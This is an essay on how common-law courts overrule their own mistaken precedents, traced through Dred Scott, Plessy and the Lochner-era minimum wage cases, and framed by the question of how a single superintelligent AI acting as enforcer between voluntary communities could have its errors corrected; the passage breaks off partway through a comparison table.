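# How courts correct mistakes as judges change, and what could do so for a single superintelligent enforcer

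## How courts overrule themselves and what counts as an error

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges make law as well as apply it. When a senior court answers a new legal question, its ruling becomes a precedent, a past ruling that lawyers expect later courts to follow. Courts keep to precedent unless there is a special reason to depart from it, a practice called stare decisis (Latin for "standing by things decided"). Some precedents are very bad, and the usual example is the US Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. Many of the worst rulings eventually fell, often after the judges who made them had died or retired, but it is unclear how much the change of judges contributed. This also matters for a superintelligent AI that enforced the rules between communities. It too would make rulings, but it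 would not die or retire, so its mistakes would need some other remedy.

### How a precedent binds and how it loses force

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explained in 2018 that a lower court must strictly follow the courts above it (vertical stare decisis), while a supreme court follows its own past decisions as a matter of policy and can set them aside (horizontal stare decisis). Self-correction concerns the horizontal kind. The case for a court following its own precedents is mostly practical, because people can plan around stable rules and litigants do not have to reargue old points. Justice Lewis Powell also worried about legitimacy, and thought that without stare decisis the US Constitution would be "nothing more than what five Justices say it is".

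Only part of a judgment binds later courts. According to *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (Burrows, 2024), a lecture Burrows gave as a justice of that court, the binding part is the rule or principle that explains the result. Courts can reject the reasoning behind that rule and still keep the rule. In *Anns v Merton*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that local building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants for economic loss from defective foundations. The Lords later rejected the general test for negligence that they had used in *Anns*, but the inspectors still owed the duty until the Lords overruled *Anns* itself, 13 years after deciding it.

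A court overrules itself when it rejects a rule from one of its own earlier decisions. This differs from reversing a lower court on appeal. A court can also limit a precedent without overruling it. It distinguishes a precedent when it finds a factual difference that makes the rule inapplicable to the new case, though the rule still applies to other cases. If judges distinguish a precedent often enough, or keep interpreting it more strictly, they narrow it until it covers almost nothing.

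The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is a recent example of how narrowing a precedent can lead to overruling it. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had held that a president could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, except for a cause listed in the statute. By the majority's account, the Court applied that ruling only once afterwards, in 1958. In 1988 it conceded that the commission's powers had been at least partly executive all along, which undercut the original reasoning, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the ruling to new situations. In June 2026 six justices wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's*, they overruled it. The three dissenters disputed this history and read the 1988 case as having applied and expanded *Humphrey's*, so some caution is warranted when an overruling court says a precedent had already lost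 its force.

Judges sometimes overrule earlier decisions without saying so. Burrows lists several British cases of this kind and suspects that judges may find it awkward to say they are discarding the work of past or present colleagues. He wants the practice to stop, partly because it can lead readers to mistake an ordinary development of the law for an overruling.

Other bodies can undo a ruling too, which lawyers call an override. If a court misreads a statute, the legislature can pass a clearer one. If the ruling rests on the constitution, undoing it takes an amendment, which is very hard to get in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, amendments have overturned only five Supreme Court precedents in the country's history. One was an 1895 decision against the federal income tax, which the Sixteenth Amendment overturned after eighteen years of agitation.

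### Brandeis's reason for overruling constitutional cases

The standard justification for treating constitutional precedents as weaker than others is that constitutions are hard to amend. Justice Louis Brandeis gave this justification in his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co* (1932). The case was about whether the federal government could tax an oil company's income from land it leased from Oklahoma, which used its share of the proceeds for schools. The majority followed a 1922 precedent and held that the income could not be taxed, on the theory that taxing the company meant taxing the state. Brandeis thought the precedent was wrong and wanted the Court to say so.

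Brandeis wrote that in most matters it is more important that a rule be settled than that it be "settled right", and that this commonly holds even for serious errors, provided a legislature can correct them. But he argued that legislative correction is "practically impossible" for constitutional errors, so the Court has to correct those itself. He compared this process with trial and error in the physical sciences.

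He gave a second reason, which people quote less often. He observed that most constitutional disputes concern how an agreed rule applies to existing conditions, such as whether a regulation is unreasonable or whether a tax really burdens a state. These questions are closer to fact than to law. An earlier court may have had poor evidence, or conditions may have changed since, and in either case a later court should feel free to reconsider the question. The Court adopted his view of the tax in 1938, when it overruled both the 1922 precedent and *Burnet*.

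Courts follow the two-tier rule more loosely than its wording suggests. Brandeis himself listed, in a long footnote, cases in which the Court had overruled decisions that legislation could have fixed, and Strang and Poole, in *The Historical (In)accuracy of the Brandeis Dichotomy*, question whether his distinction was historically accurate. It is also unclear which tier judge-made doctrine belongs in. Blackman (2014), in *Stare Decisis for Judge-Made Law*, describes a securities case in which the majority kept a precedent partly because Congress "remains free to alter what we have done". Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the rule had never come from Congress.

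Burrows doubts that legislatures can be relied on to correct judicial errors. Parliament is short of time and unlikely to act on technical points of law, so he thinks courts should adopt the reading they believe is correct and leave Parliament free to reject it. This seems right to the extent that a legislature's silence is weak evidence that it approves of a ruling. If so, the legislature's power to override courts protects against judicial error less than Brandeis assumed, even outside constitutional law.

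### The factors the US Supreme Court weighs

Disagreement with an old decision is not supposed to be enough. The Court asks for a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", and in *Janus*, a 2018 case on union fees, it listed what it looks at. The Congressional Research Service gives examples for each item:

- The quality of the precedent's reasoning. In 1943 the Court rebutted point by point its own three-year-old decision allowing schools to compel pupils to salute the flag.
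- Whether the rule is workable. The Court dropped a test that turned on "traditional" government functions after nine years in which lower courts could not tell which functions were traditional.
- Consistency with related decisions, whether later cases have eroded the precedent or it was an outlier from the start.
- Developments since the decision, including new facts or a new understanding of old ones.
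- Reliance, meaning the harm to people and institutions that have arranged their affairs around the rule. This usually counts in favour of keeping it. In 2000 the Court declined to overrule *Miranda*, despite doubts about its reasoning, partly because the police warnings it required had become part of the national culture.

The list of factors is not exhaustive, and the Court has never said how much weight each one carries. Judges can also use the same factor to argue for opposite results. When the Court struck down a ban on gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the majority said the precedent it was overruling was inconsistent with two later cases. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that those two cases were the outliers.

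Courts treat reliance just as flexibly. In 1992 three justices kept the core of *Roe v. Wade*, the Court's 1973 abortion decision, largely because people had organised their lives around it. Thirty years later the Court overturned both *Roe* and the 1992 decision by six votes to three, as the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* (2022) notes. In *Slaughter* the majority accepted that Congress may well have relied on the old rule when it designed agencies, but refused to count this as a legitimate interest. *A President Unbound*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, concludes that the Court gave stare decisis little if any weight. The factors are probably best read as a list of arguments a judge has to make in public. They do not let anyone predict the outcome, and the Congressional Research Service says much the same.

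### The House of Lords binds and releases itself

Britain followed the opposite policy. In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), the House of Lords held that it had no power to rehear a question it had already decided. Lawyers usually date the rule from that case, although Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, notes that it has earlier roots. Under the rule, only Parliament could correct a mistake by the Lords. Brandeis thought the practice tolerable in England because Parliament was free to correct any judicial error.

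On 26 July 1966, the House of Lords stopped treating its own past decisions as strictly binding. In a statement of a few paragraphs, Gardiner (1966), the Lord Chancellor, told the House on behalf of all the law lords that too rigid an adherence to precedent could cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the development of the law. The Lords would still treat their past decisions as normally binding but would "depart from a previous decision when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements after the fact, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The judges had made the old rule themselves, and they ended it by announcement, without a request from a litigant or a statute requiring it.

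They then used the freedom sparingly. In what appears to be the first case, in 1972, a six-year-old boy had been hurt on a live railway line beside a fence that had been broken for months. The Lords held that the railway owed even a trespasser a limited duty of care, and overruled a decision of 1929 to the contrary. Burrows counts 14 express uses of the 1966 statement by the Lords up to 2009, and three by the UK Supreme Court, which replaced them, up to early 2024. (Another scholar puts the figure for the Lords at almost 25.)

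The court is reluctant to overrule itself partly because it usually hears cases in panels of five, drawn from twelve justices. If a second panel could replace one reasonable view with another, a third could switch back, and the law would depend on which justices happened to be sitting. The court therefore enlarges the panel to at least seven when a party asks it to overrule an earlier decision, and Burrows would have it overrule only where that decision was clearly wrong in law.

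### Three meanings of error

People may call a ruling a mistake because the court misread the law, relied on a false factual premise, or did something morally wrong. Rulings have one of these faults without the others more often than one might expect.

The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) corrected an error that was largely a misreading of another court's case law. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, a majority of the court had held that adults who lack the mental capacity to choose their care arrangements are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. The majority meant to follow the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2026, seven justices unanimously concluded that the European court had never adopted such a test and instead weighs many features of a person's situation, including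 whether the person seems content with it. They overruled the 2014 decision, which Clement and Gannon (2026), two barristers, called a rare step. The old test gave more people legal safeguards, including the right to have a court review their confinement, so someone could consistently think that *Cheshire West* misread the law and still support its test as policy.

A ruling's factual premise may be false from the start or become false later. For decades the US Supreme Court barred states from making a retailer collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state. Internet shopping then grew until states were losing, by one estimate, up to $33 billion a year, and in 2018 the Court abandoned the rule, citing the change in the economy. One can accept that decision without thinking the earlier judges were careless or unjust. The Court also cited newer psychological knowledge when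 it rejected *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision upholding racial segregation, but outdated psychology was not the main thing wrong with that ruling.

Finally, a correct reading of the law can lead to a moral wrong. The original US Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. A judge who sent someone back under that clause may have made no legal or factual mistake, but what he did was still monstrous.

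Official tests for overruling deal mainly with law and fact, and moral wrong has a less secure place in them. Still, the English jurist William Blackstone accepted in 1765 that judges might abandon precedents that were "flatly absurd or unjust", and Gardiner also spoke of injustice. An overruling shows only that a later majority believed there was an error, and that majority may itself be mistaken.

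### Systematic and correlated error

The damage errors do also depends on whether judges make them in the same cases. Suppose three judges decide by majority who caused a car crash, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if all three adopt the report of the same expert, who is wrong one time in ten, the panel will be wrong in 10% of cases and be no more accurate than a single judge. The tendency of several decision-makers to be wrong on the same questions is called correlated error.

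Systematic error leans the same way in case after case. If the expert's method always overestimates speed, the mistakes all go against drivers and will not average out, even over a thousand cases. If the expert's mistakes favoured drivers half the time, the judges' errors would still be correlated with each other, but they would not be systematic. A judge sitting alone can also be systematically biased, even though there are no colleagues whose errors could correlate with that judge's.

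### A single enforcer between communities

Nozick (1974) ended his defence of a minimal state, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, with a chapter called "A Framework for Utopia". He argued that no one way of life suits everybody, so the state should be a framework within which people form communities of their own choosing. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a community based on private property alongside a commune or kibbutz, and a devout community alongside a secular one. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, similarly imagined an archipelago of voluntary communities, each with its own rules, under a central government that keeps the peace between them.

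Both schemes need someone to interpret a short list of rules, above all that members may leave and that communities may not harm outsiders. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* quotes a critic who points out that a state protecting the right of exit must decide how easy leaving should be. The interpreter would have to decide whether a commune that holds all property in common owes a departing member a share, and whether a child really has a right to leave if her community has never told her about the others. Harm to outsiders is no easier to define, since smoke and river pollution cross borders, and so do preachers and recruiters.

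A single enforcer here means a hypothetical superintelligent AI that alone interprets and enforces such rules. It could misread the exit rule, underestimate the harm a factory does to people downstream, or faithfully apply a rule that is unjust to children. Unless its designers put some body above it, no legislature could override its rulings, so by Brandeis's reasoning it should be more willing to overrule its own precedents. Because the same system would hear every case, the British worry about rival panels switching the law back and forth would not arise, but no new panel would ever reconsider its rulings either. A mistaken view of what exit requires would apply in every community at once.

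## How Dred Scott, Plessy and Lochner were abandoned

*Dred Scott* (1857), *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and *Lochner v. New York* (1905) are among the US Supreme Court's most condemned decisions, and none of them is law today. Most of the judges who made them had left the Court by the time the rulings were abandoned. Their successors deserve some credit for the end of *Plessy* and *Lochner*, though less than they usually get, and almost none for the end of *Dred Scott*, which the Court never overruled.

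### Dred Scott and the Civil War

Dred Scott was an enslaved man in Missouri. In 1834 his owner, an army surgeon named Emerson, took him to Illinois, a free state, and two years later to Fort Snelling, in a territory where Congress had banned slavery. Emerson brought Scott and his family back to Missouri in 1838. Scott later sued for his freedom and won before a Missouri jury, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment. He then sued in federal court, which could hear the case only if he was a citizen of a different state from the man who now claimed to own him.

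In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Scott by seven votes to two. According to the summary that opens the official report, Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion held that a free Black person whose ancestors had come to the country as slaves was not a citizen, so Scott had no right to sue. It also held that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories, because the Constitution recognised slaves as property and citizens could take their property there. Taney thought that any change in public feeling about Black people since the founding could not alter what the Constitution meant.

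Justice Benjamin Curtis disputed Taney's history in his dissent. He pointed out, in a passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Excerpts From Majority and Dissenting Opinions*, that free Black men had been citizens of five states when the country ratified its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and could vote there if they met the other qualifications. If Curtis was right, Taney was wrong about the facts as well as the law, apart from the moral wrong of the result. But Curtis resigned within months and the other dissenter, John McLean, died in 1861, so turnover removed both dissenters while most of the majority remained on the Court.

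Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois, hoped the Court would correct itself. In *Speech on Dred Scott Decision*, three months after the decision, he called the ruling erroneous and noted that the Court "has often over-ruled its own decisions". He promised to do what he could to have it overrule this one, and offered no resistance in the meantime. As president, he was able to appoint new justices, as this plan required. The ABA Journal's *The Dawn of a Republican Court* counts five new justices between 1862 and 1864, the first of 14 Republican appointments in a row. Three of the five replaced men who had voted against Scott, including Taney. Of the other two, one succeeded McLean and one filled a new tenth seat, as the list of seats in Sheehan (2023), *Transformation of the Republican Party*, shows.

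None of the justices Lincoln appointed ever voted on *Dred Scott*. In June 1862, during the Civil War, Congress banned slavery in the territories by ordinary statute, although Taney's opinion had denied it that power. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery nationwide in December 1865, after the war had killed more than 600,000 people. Congress then declared in the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that people born in the country were citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), there was concern that a statute alone could not override the ruling, and Congress also wanted to put citizenship beyond the power of later legislatures. It therefore wrote birthright citizenship into the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868. Two of the seven justices in Taney's majority, Samuel Nelson and Robert Grier, were still on the Court then, going by the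 dates in Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 1835*.

Lincoln's appointments did matter, but less directly. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Court upheld his naval blockade of the South by five votes to four, with all three justices he had appointed by then in the majority. (The other two, Grier and James Wayne, had voted against Scott.) Losing the case would have embarrassed the government during the war that ended slavery. The new justices also made it unlikely that the Court would obstruct the postwar settlement. They might well have overruled *Dred Scott* if someone had brought them a suitable case, though by then this was no longer necessary.

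The Fourteenth Amendment settled the citizenship of Black Americans, but judges still had to interpret it. In *Trump v. Barbara*, in June 2026, the justices accepted that its Citizenship Clause had undone *Dred Scott* but disagreed about how much further it went. A majority held that it covers nearly everyone born on US soil. Justice Clarence Thomas would have limited it to the children of people who had made the country their permanent home. The amendment also promised equal protection, but twenty-eight years after ratification, the Court held in *Plessy* that states could still separate people by race. The majority included Stephen Field, whom Lincoln had appointed.

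### Plessy and the lawsuits against it

*Plessy* was a test case. Louisiana passed a law in 1890 requiring separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers, and a citizens' committee in New Orleans set out to have it struck down. In June 1892 Homer Plessy, who had one Black great-grandparent, sat in a white carriage, refused to move, and was arrested, as the committee had arranged. In 1896 he lost in the Supreme Court by seven votes to one, with one justice not taking part. Justice Henry Brown wrote for the majority that separation did not in itself imply inferiority, and that if Black people thought it did, that was their own interpretation.

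The committee's suit backfired by giving Southern states, which were already passing segregation laws, a Supreme Court decision to rely on. Justice John Marshall Harlan, a former slaveholder from Kentucky, dissented. He wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and predicted that the ruling would prove as pernicious as *Dred Scott*. He thought everyone knew that the real purpose of the statute was to keep Black people away from white people, so he was objecting that the majority had got both the law and an obvious fact wrong.

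Replacing the justices was not enough to overturn *Plessy*. The last of those who had sat in 1896, Edward White, died in office in 1921, but the ruling stood for another 33 years. In 1927 the Court unanimously let Mississippi send a Chinese American girl to a school for Black children, relying on *Plessy* among other cases. Even the widely admired Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis joined that opinion. The new justices had grown up with the same rule, and most of the white public still supported it.

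The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading civil-rights organisation, began a planned series of suits in the 1930s. Its lawyers, led first by Charles Hamilton Houston and then by Thurgood Marshall, started with law and other graduate schools. Southern states had very few of these for Black students, so the lawyers could prove inequality without asking a court to reject "separate but equal", the doctrine that judges had drawn from *Plessy*. In 1938 they won a ruling that Missouri could not meet its duty of equal treatment by paying for a Black applicant to study law in another state.

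Larson recounts the next steps in *What If Chief Justice Fred Vinson Had Not Died*. In 1948 the Court told Oklahoma to provide a Black applicant with a legal education, though it did not rule out a segregated law school. Two years later, in *Sweatt v. Painter*, it ordered the University of Texas to admit Heman Sweatt to its law school, although the state had opened a separate one for Black students. Chief Justice Fred Vinson compared the schools' faculties and libraries but gave more weight to qualities that can't be measured, such as the standing of their alumni. He also noted that the new school would cut Sweatt off from 85% of the Texas population, including most of the lawyers, judges and jurors he would later deal with.

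On the same day the Court ruled for George McLaurin. The University of Oklahoma had admitted him to a graduate course but made him sit in an anteroom beside the classroom and eat at a different time from everyone else. After these cases, a state's segregated graduate school could hardly pass the test. Justice Tom Clark had told his colleagues that if anyone thought this undermined *Plessy*, "then let it fall as have many Nineteenth Century oracles". He later said that the Court had implicitly overruled it in these cases.

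Lower courts still had to follow *Plessy* for ordinary schools. In Clarendon County, South Carolina, two Black schools had no desks at all. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Court History*, a federal court ordered the county to equalise its schools as soon as possible but, citing *Plessy*, refused to order white schools to admit Black children. The NAACP then asked the Supreme Court to reject segregated schooling outright. The justices heard the case in December 1952, together with *Brown v. Board of Education* from Kansas and several others.

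The justices discussed *Brown v. Board of Education* without taking a formal vote, and accounts of where they stood differ. HistoryNet counts four justices ready to end school segregation and four who found it constitutional, with Felix Frankfurter willing to end it only in the city of Washington. Justice William Douglas, whose recollection appears in ThinkProgress' *Brown v. Board of Education Came Very Close*, also counted four certain votes to end it. He thought Vinson, Clark and Stanley Reed were inclined to uphold segregation, and that Frankfurter and Robert Jackson considered it probably constitutional. Frankfurter claimed that he would have supplied the fifth vote against segregation. Both men were writing after the event and disliked each other, so neither account is strong evidence on its own. On any count, the justices had no secure majority, and they ordered the lawyers to argue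 the case again.

Vinson died of a heart attack on 8 September 1953, before the case was reargued, and President Dwight Eisenhower replaced him with Earl Warren, the governor of California. According to Oyez's *1953 deliberations*, only Reed defended segregation when the justices next discussed the case. He accepted that the Constitution was dynamic and that times had changed since *Plessy*, but he did not think that separate schools denied anyone liberty. A straw vote some months later was eight to one against segregation.

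The Jackson List's *Nine Votes, Nine Present* (2018) reports that Reed had drafted what could have become a dissent. By the spring of 1954 he had decided not to use it. Reed's law clerk later recalled that Warren told Reed he was now alone and asked whether a dissent would really be best for the country. Reed may therefore have changed his vote without changing his mind about the law. The Court announced its unanimous decision on 17 May 1954.

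*Brown* rejected "separate but equal" only in public education, and the Court did not end segregation on city buses until 1956. The Court also let school districts desegregate slowly. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children, and the share rose quickly only after Congress and the president put federal money and enforcement behind the ruling. The influence of Harlan's dissent is hard to trace. Marshall is said to have read it aloud to colleagues when he was discouraged, and the NAACP quoted it in briefs, but Warren's opinion in *Brown* did not cite it.

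### How Brown might have gone under Vinson

Many historians come close to saying that Chief Justice Vinson's death decided *Brown*, which would mean that one of the most celebrated corrections in legal history depended on when one judge died. Larson disagrees with them but quotes several. Richard Kluger thought Vinson "almost certainly not ready" to support the end of segregation, and Michael Klarman wrote that Vinson could "readily reaffirm *Plessy*". Irving Lefberg thought the best possible result under Vinson was a six-to-three decision with the chief justice in dissent. He thought it more likely that a search for unanimity would have led to a vague compromise that hardly touched *Plessy*.

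Some direct evidence supports them. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Justice's commitment sealed Brown's fate* (2004) quotes an internal note in which Vinson wrote that "Congress has not declared there should be no segregation". His Court was also badly split, and in his last term it was unanimous in only 19% of its cases, a record low.

Larson expected to agree with these historians when he began his research, and came to think it somewhat more likely than not that Vinson would have written a unanimous opinion against school segregation. He lists his reasons in SCOTUSblog's *What if Chief Justice Fred Vinson had not died in 1953?*:

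- Vinson had written unanimous opinions for Black litigants in the most important race cases he faced. In private discussion he had suggested that graduate schools did not differ meaningfully from other schools.
- He almost always supported the federal government, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations both urged the Court to strike down school segregation.
- He was fiercely anti-communist, and government lawyers had told the Court that segregation damaged the United States in its struggle with communism.
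- His friend President Harry Truman had staked the 1948 election on civil rights.

The first reason is the strongest, but Vinson could decide all of those cases without rejecting *Plessy*. He had also started out on the other side in both 1950 cases. Larson rightly takes this to show that he was open to persuasion, but it also suggests that he needed persuading. The remaining reasons concern politics rather than law. If they would have decided Vinson's vote, *Brown* owed more to pressure from outside the Court than most accounts allow.

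The Court would probably have had a majority against segregation even if Vinson had lived. By Douglas's count, five justices were in doubt in 1952, and four of them signed Warren's opinion in 1954. With Vinson alive, the opponents of segregation would have needed to win over only one of the five, and three of them (Frankfurter, Jackson and Clark) sided with Warren within months of his arrival. The main doubt about this argument is that a fifth vote is much harder to cast than a sixth. Once Warren had joined the four justices already opposed to segregation, the others knew that it would lose and could choose whether to join or dissent. With Vinson still chief justice, one of them would have had to cast the deciding vote. Unanimity depended more on Warren, and a divided decision would have given southern resistance a dissent to quote.

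### Lochner, Adkins and the minimum wage

In *Lochner* (1905), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, a New York law that limited bakers' work to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. The majority held that the law violated the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts, which they found in the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on taking away liberty "without due process of law". Critics usually say that the amendment does not mention contracts and that the judges were enforcing their own economic views. Holmes made this criticism in his dissent, writing that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory". Harlan dissented separately because he thought there was good evidence that long hours in bakeries harmed workers' health. Some scholars still defend *Lochner*, so calling it a mistake is more open to dispute than calling *Dred Scott* or *Plessy* one.

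The ruling soon seemed to be losing its authority. The Court upheld limits on women's working hours in 1908, and in 1917 it upheld a ten-hour limit for factory workers of both sexes without mentioning *Lochner*. William Howard Taft, who became chief justice in 1921, believed that the Court had tacitly overruled *Lochner*, according to vLex's *West Coast Hotel Company v. Parrish*. But no majority had said so, and in 1923 five justices revived *Lochner*'s reasoning in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, which struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia. This is an example of the harm that silent overruling, which Burrows objects to, can do.

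New justices had a large part in this step backwards. In 1917 the Court had split four to four over a similar minimum wage law from Oregon, which left that law in force. By 1923 four of those eight justices had been replaced, and two of the newcomers, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler, voted with the majority in *Adkins*. Sutherland wrote the opinion. Taft, Holmes and Edward Sanford dissented, and Brandeis took no part. When minimum wage laws from Arizona and Arkansas reached the Court in 1925 and 1927, the three dissenters followed *Adkins*, and only Brandeis voted the other way.

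President Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, during the Great Depression, with a large programme of economic laws called the New Deal. No justice died or retired during his first term. His party was also weak in the lower courts. In the autumn of 1933, only 28% of the 266 federal judges were Democrats (Leuchtenberg 2010). The administration delayed test cases as long as it could, but from 1935 the Court struck down one major New Deal law after another. The Court had four conservatives (Sutherland, Butler, Willis Van Devanter and James McReynolds) and three liberals (Brandeis, Harlan Stone and Benjamin Cardozo), so Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts held the deciding votes.

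In June 1936, Roberts joined the four conservatives in *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo* to strike down New York's minimum wage for women. The decision was unpopular even with Roosevelt's opponents, and the Republican platform that month endorsed state minimum wage laws for women. Ten months later the same nine justices decided *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid, had sued for the difference between her pay and Washington State's minimum wage for women, $14.50 for a 48-hour week. This time Roberts voted to uphold the law, and the Court overruled *Adkins* five to four.

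Hughes wrote the majority opinion, which Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The New Deal* reprints. "The Constitution does not speak of freedom of contract", he wrote. He argued that it speaks of liberty, which legislatures may reasonably regulate in the interests of the community. He also cited the Depression. When employers paid less than a living wage, taxpayers had to make up the difference in relief, which amounted to a subsidy for "unconscionable employers". Parts of the opinion have aged badly, such as its reliance on a 1908 case that had justified special laws for women by their "physical structure" and maternal functions.

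The 1923 dissents had far more visible influence here than Harlan's dissent had in *Brown*. Hughes quoted Taft and Holmes at length and agreed with them. Taft had argued that a limit on hours and a minimum wage restrict a labour contract equally, since one is the multiplier and the other the multiplicand. Hughes wrote that nobody had answered this argument satisfactorily.

### Why Roberts changed his vote

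In the popular version of the story, Roberts gave in to a threat. Roosevelt proposed to enlarge the Court with justices of his own choosing, and Roberts made the "switch in time that saved nine". The order of events rules out the simplest form of this story:

- 1 June 1936: the Court decides *Tipaldo*, with Roberts in the majority.
- Early October: four justices want to dispose of the *West Coast Hotel* appeal without argument, on the authority of *Adkins* and *Tipaldo*. Roberts votes to hear it.
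- 3 November: Roosevelt wins re-election by a landslide.
- 19 December: the justices discuss the case and split four to four, with Roberts voting to uphold the law. Stone, whose support for such laws everyone knows, is ill, so they wait for him.
- 5 February 1937: Roosevelt announces his plan to enlarge the Court.
- 29 March: the Court announces its decision.

Most of what is known about the private votes comes from a memorandum Roberts wrote in 1945, after retiring. Frankfurter published it in *Mr. Justice Roberts* (1955), after Roberts's death. By that account, Roberts did not change his mind. He had been ready to overrule *Adkins* in the spring of 1936, but New York's lawyers had not asked for that. They argued only that their law differed from the one in *Adkins*, an argument Roberts considered "disingenuous and born of timidity", so he agreed to follow *Adkins*. Butler then added a defence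 of the precedent to his majority opinion. Roberts conceded that he should then have written a separate opinion.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Roberts had written the 1934 opinion in *Nebbia v. New York*, which upheld a minimum price for milk, and it is hard to see why a state may set the price of milk but not of labour. Frankfurter also worked out that Roberts must have voted to uphold New York's unemployment insurance in November 1936. Scholars who favour this kind of explanation, usually called internalists, add that legislatures were drafting better laws and lawyers were defending them with better arguments.

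But Roberts's account leaves something unexplained. He said he could face the question in *West Coast Hotel* because this time the Court had been asked to overrule *Adkins*. According to Hughes's opinion, though, the lawyers defending the law again tried to distinguish *Adkins*, by arguing that hotels were a special kind of business. Hughes called the effort "obviously futile" and reconsidered *Adkins* anyway. If the Court could do that in 1937, it is not obvious why Roberts thought it could not in 1936. He was also defending his own reputation nine years after the events.

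Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, tested whether Roberts's voting changed. They collected all 334 divided decisions from early 1932 to mid-1941 and used them to estimate each justice's position on a line from liberal to conservative, with justices who often voted together placed close to each other. Roberts moved sharply to the left in the term that began in October 1936. The raw figures also show this shift. The share of divided cases in which he sided with a united liberal bloc fell steadily from 75% in the 1931 term to 18% in the 1935 term, then jumped to 73%. His agreement with a united conservative bloc dropped from 68% to 18%.

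These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that Roberts had been moving gradually towards the New Deal since *Nebbia*, because they show that he had been moving away from the liberals for several years. Another possibility is that the cases changed and Roberts did not. Ho and Quinn reply that if Roberts's position is held fixed, all the other justices must have moved sharply to the right at the same moment, which makes little sense. This reply is good but not conclusive. A judge in the middle who cares how a law is drafted will vote differently when the drafting improves, while colleagues with firmer views on either side will not, and in the voting data that would look much like a change of mind.

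Ho and Quinn estimate that the shift most likely came at the start of the 1936 term, before the Court issued *West Coast Hotel*, but they do not try to explain it. Externalists, who stress political causes, point to the election and to growing threats in Congress to curb the courts. The election could have influenced the December vote. It is less likely to have influenced Roberts's October vote to hear the appeal, because it had not happened yet and the best-known poll, by the *Literary Digest*, was predicting a comfortable Republican win. The October vote did not decide the case, however, and Roberts was not sure he had even told his colleagues his reason for it. Given the dates, he could not have been giving in to the court-packing plan, but he may have been responding to the public anger over *Tipaldo* or to the election.

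The decision probably helped defeat Roosevelt's court-packing plan more than the plan influenced the decision. Vladeck argues in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* that once the Court seemed to be moderating its views, Congress had less reason to support Roosevelt, and Roosevelt put less effort into the fight. The Senate rejected the plan by 70 votes to 20, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

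### How Roosevelt's appointees made the change last

*West Coast Hotel* was decided by a single vote, that of Justice Roberts. Ho and Quinn's estimates suggest that his move to the left was temporary, and that within three terms he was the most conservative justice on the Court, to the right even of McReynolds. By then his vote was no longer needed. Van Devanter had retired in 1937, soon after Congress guaranteed full pay to justices who stepped down, and Roosevelt had appointed five justices by 1940. Ho and Quinn conclude that the lasting change was overwhelmingly due to these appointees. In February 1941, three days after the last of the four conservatives retired, the Court unanimously upheld a national minimum wage for men and women.

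Earlier appointments also mattered, although people often treat 1937 as a pure case of a judge changing sides because nobody joined or left the Court between *Tipaldo* and *West Coast Hotel*. None of the five justices who overruled *Adkins* had voted in it. Four had joined the Court since 1923, and Brandeis had not taken part. The four members of the *Adkins* majority still on the Court all dissented, despite fourteen years of argument and the worst depression in the country's history.

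In the 1992 abortion case that kept the core of *Roe v. Wade*, the Court attributed *Brown* and *West Coast Hotel* to changed facts, or a changed understanding of facts, that the country could understand, not to new justices. It warned against overruling on "a ground no firmer than a change in our membership", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (2005) recounts. The Court's explanation fits *West Coast Hotel* fairly well, since Hughes cited the Depression, but it is less convincing for *Brown*. Warren cited new psychological research on the harm of segregation, but Harlan had understood its purpose without such research in 1896. The Congressional Research Service suggests that *Brown* arguably forced social change more than it responded to it.

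### The three cases compared

| Ruling and what ended it | New judges | Changed minds | Outside force | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857), ended by the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments (1865, 1868) | Five of the seven in the majority had gone by 1868, but their successors never voted on the ruling | None that mattered | Decisive: civil war, then constitutional amendment | 11 |
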